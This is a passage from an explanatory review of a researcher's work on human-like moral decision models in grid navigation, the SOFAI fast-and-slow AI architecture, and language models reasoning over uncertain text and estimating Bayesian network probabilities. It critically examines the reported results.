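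In the grid, the options are moves instead of dishes, and the two aspects are reaching the goal and respecting the constraints. Glazier and colleagues compared this approach with two simpler methods. A greedy agent takes the move with the highest rating from either policy, while a weighted-average agent mixes the two policies' probabilities.

The weighted average cannot reproduce the well-known human tendency to favour a compromise. Suppose the goal policy gives three moves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average leaves the middle move at 1/3. The other two share the remaining 2/3, so the compromise is never more likely than both of them. Glazier and colleagues rely on earlier psychological work to argue that MDFT can make the compromise the most likely choice.

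They then ran the agents on 100 random grids, with 200 demonstrations for each and eleven weightings of the goal against the constraints. The MDFT agent reached the goal in fewer moves than the weighted-average agent at every weighting. It also broke fewer constraints and received lower penalties.

These results show that the agent navigates well, but not that it behaves like a person. The demonstrations came from a program that followed the best possible policy for the constrained grid, so an agent that comes close to them is imitating optimal behaviour. The reason for using a psychological model was that people often don't behave optimally.

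### Comparing the model with people

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022), which Venable co-wrote, added human choices and gave the constraints a moral meaning. Constraints on moves stand for rules about actions, such as "don't drive too fast", and constraints on cells stand for outcomes to avoid, such as putting people in danger.

The researchers turned each of the 81 cells of one grid into a question about a road junction, where each road had one score for speed and another for safety. They recruited 185 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who answered nine questions per survey, giving an average of 21 answers per cell. The researchers then built 200 "human" trips by starting at the first cell and repeatedly picking a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of people who had chosen it.

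At every weighting, MDFT matched these trips better than the weighted average did. The best match gave the goal a weight of 0.2 and the constraints 0.8, which Loreggia and colleagues took as a sign that participants cared much more about safety than speed. But the remaining difference was 0.26 on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and the maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm. The paper's claim that the agent "faithfully" mimics people therefore seems too strong.

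The survey was also a favourable test for the model. It presented every choice as two numbers, speed and safety, the same two aspects the model uses. No participant planned a whole trip, so someone who might accept one risky road but not three in a row could not show it. Choosing between scores on a screen is also quite different from making a moral decision.

### Fast solvers, slow solvers and metacognition

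Glazier and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by announcing a system that would combine quick reactions with deliberation. The idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which distinguishes quick, intuitive judgement (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) had set out a research agenda based on this distinction. Its eleven authors included Rossi, Mattei and Loreggia but not Venable. She did co-write a paper with the same main title (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), which described a design called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI".

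Venable co-authored two 2025 articles on the current version. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025), published in the August issue of the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes the general design. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the navigation experiment in detail. The second article's contribution statement does not mention Venable, so her part in the experiment is uncertain, but the slow solver uses the choice model she had studied with Rahgooy.

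The design has three main parts. Fast solvers always run first and propose an answer from past experience. A metacognitive module, which monitors the system's own thinking, then decides whether to accept that answer or call a slow solver. Slow solvers reason about the problem in several steps, which takes longer, and run only when the module calls them.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the navigation system handles one move. The agent has made three straight moves and broken one constraint, so its score is −62.

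1. The fast solver looks up earlier moves from this cell and proposes going up, because that has led to the best results. Its confidence is 0.6.
2. The module calculates its trust in the fast solver. This is the lower of the solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint, here 0.8, so trust is 0.6.
3. The module would accept the move at once if trust were above a "risk aversion" level, here 0.5, and the trip were going about as well as usual. Trust is high enough, but trips usually reach this cell with a score of about −20, so the module looks further.
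4. It checks the time. The slow solver needs about 20 milliseconds and 200 remain, which gives a cost of 20/200 = 0.1. If the cost were above 1, the module would have to accept the fast move.
5. It estimates from past trips how much better the slow solver would do, on a scale comparable with the cost. The answer is 0.3, which is more than 0.1, so it calls the slow solver.
6. The slow solver runs the MDFT process, switching attention between the goal and the constraints, and chooses to go left instead.

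The system stores the move and its result, which the fast solver can use on later trips. Occasionally the module picks a solver at random to keep learning about both. It also reviews its choices. In the version that Fabiano and colleagues describe, after every 25 trips it works out how some recent trips would have gone if the slow solver had taken over from the first fast move. If they would have gone better, the module becomes more likely to call the slow solver.

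### What the experiment found

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues ran 500 trips on each of ten random grids. They tried five fast solvers, which differed in how often they moved at random. The table gives averages per trip for two of them. A reward closer to zero is better.

| System | Time (milliseconds) | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow solver alone | 236 | −208 | 11.5 |
| Fast solver alone, 25% random moves | 1.3 | −453 | 12.2 |
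| SOFAI with that fast solver | 70 | −121 | 9.4 |
| Fast solver alone, no random moves | 26 | −622 | 21.6 |
| SOFAI with that fast solver | 100 | −156 | 16.3 |

With the partly random fast solver, the combination earned a better reward than either solver alone and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. One reason is that the fast solver can reuse good moves that the slow solver found. A little randomness also helps it escape loops of repeated bad moves.

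Both articles overstate the result. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues write that SOFAI beats the slow solver "on all counts", but when SOFAI used the non-random fast solver, its trips were longer than the slow solver's, at 16.3 moves against 11.5. Fabiano and colleagues use that version and claim that it beats both solvers on length, reward and time, although the fast solver alone was also quicker than SOFAI.

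Some of the figures for violated constraints come from further runs. In grids that penalised four directions of movement, the partly random fast solver broke 4.7 constraints per trip, the slow solver 2.6 and SOFAI 1.6. With three penalised directions, however, the slow solver broke 0.38 constraints against SOFAI's 0.61, and its reward was −40 against SOFAI's −94. SOFAI was still faster, taking 37 milliseconds against 63. With the non-random fast solver, SOFAI broke 0.11 constraints, though its trips were again longer than the slow solver's. So whether SOFAI makes better decisions than the slow solver depends on the grid and on the fast solver it uses.

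As intended, raising the risk aversion setting from 0 to 1 cut violations from 1.75 per trip to 0.94, while the slow solver's share of the moves rose from 22% to 34%.

The balance between the solvers also changed with experience. With the non-random fast solver, SOFAI relied heavily on the slow solver at first and used the fast one more after about 150 trips. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the change came after about 450 of 1,000 trips. When the researchers made the fast solver completely random, SOFAI kept relying mostly on the slow one.

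### Beyond the grid

A small grid leaves out much of what makes ethical limits difficult. Every violation carries the same 50-point penalty, and the learner from 2021 can only find constraints on the 92 features its designers listed. A system that learned from drivers could not discover that they slow down near schools unless its designers had included schools as a feature. Greene and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2016 about rules that fail to cover unforeseen cases.

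The SOFAI researchers can partly answer this, because they also tested the design on planning, where a program has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) had developed this version in *Fast and Slow Planning*, without Venable. The fast solver is a language model trained on planning problems, and the slow solvers are conventional planning programs. Here the module can simulate the proposed plan and check whether it reaches the goals, so it doesn't need to rely on the fast solver's confidence.

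The 2025 article reports results on 100 problems from each of six standard planning domains, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. The language model alone produced correct plans for 71% of the problems, and the planner FastDownward did so for 76%. Together they solved 84%, in about half FastDownward's average time. A second planner, LPG, solved every problem alone in an average of 0.7 seconds. Adding the language model to LPG raised the share of plans that were as short as possible from 46% to 76%, but increased the average time to 2.4 seconds. These results suggest that the design is useful outside the grid. They don't show whether the method for learning constraints would work elsewhere, because the planning problems had no ethical limits.

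### Is the mind really fast and slow?

Psychologists disagree about the theory behind the design. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* describes extensive evidence for the basic division, such as people's tendency to accept an illogical argument when they find its conclusion believable. But *Dual Process Theory of Thought and Default Mode Network* notes that the label covers theories that differ on what the two processes are. Critics argue that the features usually assigned to fast thinking, such as speed, lack of effort and lack of awareness, do not reliably occur together.

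The researchers do not need the theory to be literally true. Booch and colleagues call the two systems "metaphors and short-hands" for two broad kinds of information processing, and Fabiano and colleagues say they are not trying to copy the brain at the neurological level. This defends SOFAI well as engineering, because a quick method with a slower backup can be useful regardless of how people think.

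Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compare the system's growing use of the fast solver to a person learning to drive or read. This comparison is a weaker defence of the claim that human-like behaviour emerges from the system, because they designed the system to use the fast solver more as that solver's record improves. The growing use shows that the design works, but it is little evidence about human learning.

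Before a public lecture at IHMC in Ocala, Florida, on 15 May 2025, Venable told Smiley-Height that understanding how people reason can help researchers design "smarter, more adaptable AI systems", and gave fast and slow thinking as one example. She said AI can also help scientists test and refine theories of the mind, and called this "a powerful two-way exchange". So far, her work with this group offers more evidence for the benefit to AI design. The comparison with 185 people is a modest example of the benefit to theories of the mind, because it used human choices to test a psychological model against a simpler one.

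### Copying human faults

A system that imitates human trade-offs will also imitate bad ones. Loreggia and colleagues reply that they want to predict what people will do, so that a machine can warn them when they are about to make an unethical choice. A model that reproduces human mistakes is better for that purpose than one built on the assumption that people are rational.

However, predicting what someone will do does not tell the machine whether the action is wrong. In the grid, the researchers had set the penalties, so they knew which moves were violations. A system that learned its constraints from behaviour would have no such independent standard. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the system will infer little or no penalty for speeding and will have no reason to warn anyone. Written rules, such as the hard constraints of the 2016 plan, could provide that standard.

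## Current research: language models and uncertain information

Most of Venable's 2025 papers are about large language models, programs such as GPT-4 that learn to generate text by training on huge amounts of it. She wrote the main ones with Aliakbar Nafar and Parisa Kordjamshidi of Michigan State University, and their colleague Zijun Cui joined them for one paper. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund this work. Rossi, Mattei and Loreggia were not involved in it, but Venable was still publishing with their group on fast and slow thinking.

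A University of West Florida profile describes Venable's research as being about systems that can "reason about preferences". The papers with Nafar differ from this in subject too, as they are about how likely events are rather than which events people prefer.

The first of these papers was *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers* (2023), by Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi. They trained language models to reason with uncertain rules by adding a penalty for breaking the laws of probability to the error score that training reduces. The laws therefore acted as soft constraints, like those a schedule can break at a penalty. The researchers also found that large language models struggled with these problems when given only instructions or a few examples.

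### Questions about stated probabilities

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, looked for a way around this difficulty without extra training. In their task, a model reads a text that states all the necessary probabilities and then answers a question about them.

Suppose a text gives a 30% probability of rain. The bus has an 80% chance of being late if it rains and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Adding the two cases gives the overall probability that the bus is late, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. Finding the probability that it rained, given that the bus is late, takes one more step, which is to divide 0.24 by 0.38 to get about 0.63.

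A Bayesian network represents the same information as a diagram, with an arrow from rain to the late bus and a table of probabilities for each event. The researchers' dataset, BLInD, contains texts and questions that a program generated from networks of two to ten events. Each event depends directly on at most one other, and the probabilities are random. Every question involves the whole network, so a model cannot answer by copying a number from the text.

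Nafar and colleagues tested three models on 900 questions, 100 for each network size, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true value. Wrong answers were usually far off, so a tolerance of 0.05 gave nearly the same scores.

### Handing over the calculation

The researchers compared direct answers with three methods in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. In the first, the model writes the arithmetic in Python, as in the sums above. In the second, it writes a simulation. For the bus example, the program would simulate 10,000 days, find about 3,800 with a late bus and count the rainy days among them, which would be about 2,400.

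In the third method, the model translates the text into ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities. The bus example would look like this, where ":-" means "if" and "\\+" means "not":

```
0.3::rain.
0.8::late :- rain.
0.2::late :- \+rain.
evidence(late).
query(rain).
```

The ProbLog solver then does all the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of the 900 questions that each model answered correctly.

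| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no examples | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with examples | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| Python arithmetic | 19 | 40 | 48 |
| Simulation | 46 | 87 | 94 |
| ProbLog | 62 | 89 | 98 |

The difference was greatest for large networks. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's score fell from 78% for two events to 7% for ten, but with ProbLog it fell only from 99% to 96%.

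In separate tests, GPT-4 correctly extracted every number and every link between events at all sizes, so reading was not the problem. With Python arithmetic, the model doesn't have to do the multiplication itself, but it still has to work out which products to add, and this gets harder as the network grows. For a simulation or a ProbLog program, the model only has to describe each event and what that event depends on.

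ProbLog was not always the best choice. Llama 3 answered all the two-event questions correctly with Python but only 90% with ProbLog, because it sometimes wrote faulty ProbLog code.

Oddly, when the researchers added examples that showed only the final answers, all three models fell to 1%, with identical scores at every network size. Either the models all gave much the same answers or the published table contains an error.

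BLInD is also a weak test of reading, since its sentences follow two templates that a short conventional program could translate. The researchers therefore ran a second test with 100 questions based on CLadder, a dataset with more natural wording. GPT-4 scored about 65% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% to 98% with the three programming methods. This is better evidence that the approach works on ordinary text, but the CLadder networks have at most four events. Both tests also use numerical probabilities, whereas people often write "probably" or "rarely".

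### Newer models

All three models are now several generations old. Current ones would probably do much better without a solver, so the gap between 29% and 98% is not a reliable measure of what language models can do today. Using a solver would still have an advantage, because a person can check five lines of ProbLog against the text.

Later results on related tasks are mixed. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares models with 46 people who played 4,600 games, and measures how far each player's success rate fell short of the rate achievable with the best possible inference. The average shortfall was 0.058 for people. Among models without extended reasoning, it was 0.017 for Grok 3 mini, 0.114 for GPT-5 mini and 0.188 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

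A solver also helps only with explicit questions about probability. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal and colleagues (2026) found that models often generate text that departs from the known probabilities. For example, earlier events can influence the text even when they are independent of the outcome.

Training may help with this. In Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models learned from a program that recommended flights while updating its estimate of what the user wanted. The program often chose the wrong flight early, but the researchers expected its best guesses to teach more about uncertainty than the correct answers would. They report that this kind of training teaches models to approximate probabilistic inference. Nafar and colleagues had suggested changes to training as a next step for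 their work.

### Probabilities from a model's memory

BLInD supplies every probability, but people who build Bayesian networks often lack the data to fill in the probability tables and have to ask experts. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could provide the estimates instead. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

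The researchers took 80 networks from published studies in fields such as medicine and engineering. They gave each model the diagram and a description of the events, and asked for the probabilities. The more accurate of their two main methods asks about each outcome separately and then scales the answers to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for three outcomes, the scaled values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

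They scored the estimates by KL divergence, which compares the published probabilities p with the model's estimates q:

divergence = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

A perfect match scores 0. If the published probability of an event is 20%, an estimate of 30% scores 0.04 and an estimate of 50% scores 0.28.

The five models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) all did better than a baseline that treats every outcome as equally likely, though the evidence for DeepSeek-V3 was weak. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. The task involves little calculation, which may be why reasoning didn't help. Telling models to leave out their step-by-step reasoning made no difference to the overall results.

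Equal probabilities are a weak baseline, and the study did not compare the models with human experts. The study is also inconsistent about which model suits which field. The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best for engineering, but according to the appendix, only the o3 and GPT models beat the baseline there. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the networks in training.

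### Combining estimates with data

The researchers then used the models' estimates as a starting point and corrected them with data. Their formula treats an estimate q as if it came from α imaginary observations:

new probability = (α × q + cases with this outcome) / (α + all cases)

Suppose a model estimates 20%, α is 10, and the event occurred in two of five real cases. The result is (2 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 27%, while the data alone would give 40%.

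They used the completed networks to classify cases in nine datasets, such as whether a passenger survived the *Titanic*. With ten training records and diagrams that a program had learned from data, adding GPT-4o's estimates raised the average F-score from 0.63 to 0.70. With simpler diagrams, in which each feature depends only on the category, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72. With all the training records, the gains were 0.01 and 0.03, and neither was statistically significant.

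The last of these gains comes entirely from the *Titanic* dataset, where the data-only network scored 0.11, far worse than random guessing. Without that dataset, the data-only networks average 0.77 and the combined ones 0.75.

The tests with ten records were also easier than a real shortage of data would be, because the program had learned its diagrams from the full training set and the researchers used the remaining training records to choose α. Someone with only ten records could do neither. The estimates plausibly help with small datasets, but these figures may overstate the benefit.

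*Verifiable Parameterization of Bayesian Networks from Scientific Literature* (Gottal and Matthes, 2026) addresses the same lack of raw data by using published research. An estimate with a published source is easier to check than one from a language model's memory.

### Learning from examples or recalling

A language model often does better when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns a new pattern from the examples or uses them as cues to retrieve what it learned in training. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) argues that it does both, in proportions that depend on the prompt. The paper was presented at a major language-technology conference in 2025.

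They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict numbers from three datasets: used-car prices, US medical insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school. Each test set had 300 cases. The prompts gave up to three features of each case, such as a car's mileage, and came in four versions:

- The first had 10, 30 or 100 solved examples with the real names of the features.
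- The second had the same examples with labels such as "Feature 1", so that the model had only the numbers to go on.
- The third had the real names but random answers.
- The fourth had no examples, only the names and the average and spread of the answers.

The models made their worst predictions when the answers in the examples were random, especially with 100 examples, so they were using those answers, contrary to earlier claims that these hardly matter. Real names helped most with 10 examples and made little difference with 100. With real names and 10 or 30 examples, the language models generally beat two standard statistical methods.

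The researchers measured how much the names reduced the error. If a car is worth $20,000 and the model guesses $26,000 without the names and $23,000 with them, the error falls by 50%. The typical reduction was close to zero for the Indian admissions data, which the researchers thought the models were least likely to have seen in training.

However, removing the names may not prevent recall. On the other two datasets, extra unnamed features improved the predictions in a way that didn't match the features' real importance. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models recognised the numbers themselves. If so, the results from the second version of the prompt reflect both learning and memory, and the study cannot fully separate them. The study provides stronger evidence that the models use both than it does for any estimate of how much they use each.

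The models' predictions also rose on average when the researchers sorted the examples from the lowest answer to the highest, and fell when they reversed the order. They recommend putting the examples in random order.

### Small devices, cooperating agents and paper reviews

Some of Venable's other recent papers are about edge devices, which process data where people collect or use it instead of sending it to a data centre. One of her 2025 papers compares two ways of recovering performance in compressed language models: further training, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

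*Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (2025), which Venable wrote with Molek and Fronteddu, describes a military use of language models. A user asks in ordinary language about data from networked battlefield devices. A small language model turns the question into a database query, the database finds the answer, and a language model summarises it. As with ProbLog, the model translates and a conventional program does the exact computation. But an error in the query or the summary could mislead someone making a critical decision.

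In 2024, Venable also published work on cooperating agents that learn by trial and error how to spread information through a network, and on autonomous swarms that connect parts of a changing network. A 2025 conference paper, *Toward Human-Aligned LLM Reviews for Scientific Papers*, is about making language models' reviews of research more like those of human reviewers.

### Safety warnings

In the Bayesian network paper, Nafar, Venable and their colleagues warn that beating a baseline of equal probabilities does not make a model suitable for safety-critical uses such as health care or industrial engineering. They say people should treat the model's estimates in such settings as a starting point. They also recommend testing each model in the field where it will be used, as one would check a human expert's credentials, and looking for social biases that could pass from the model into the network's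 decisions.
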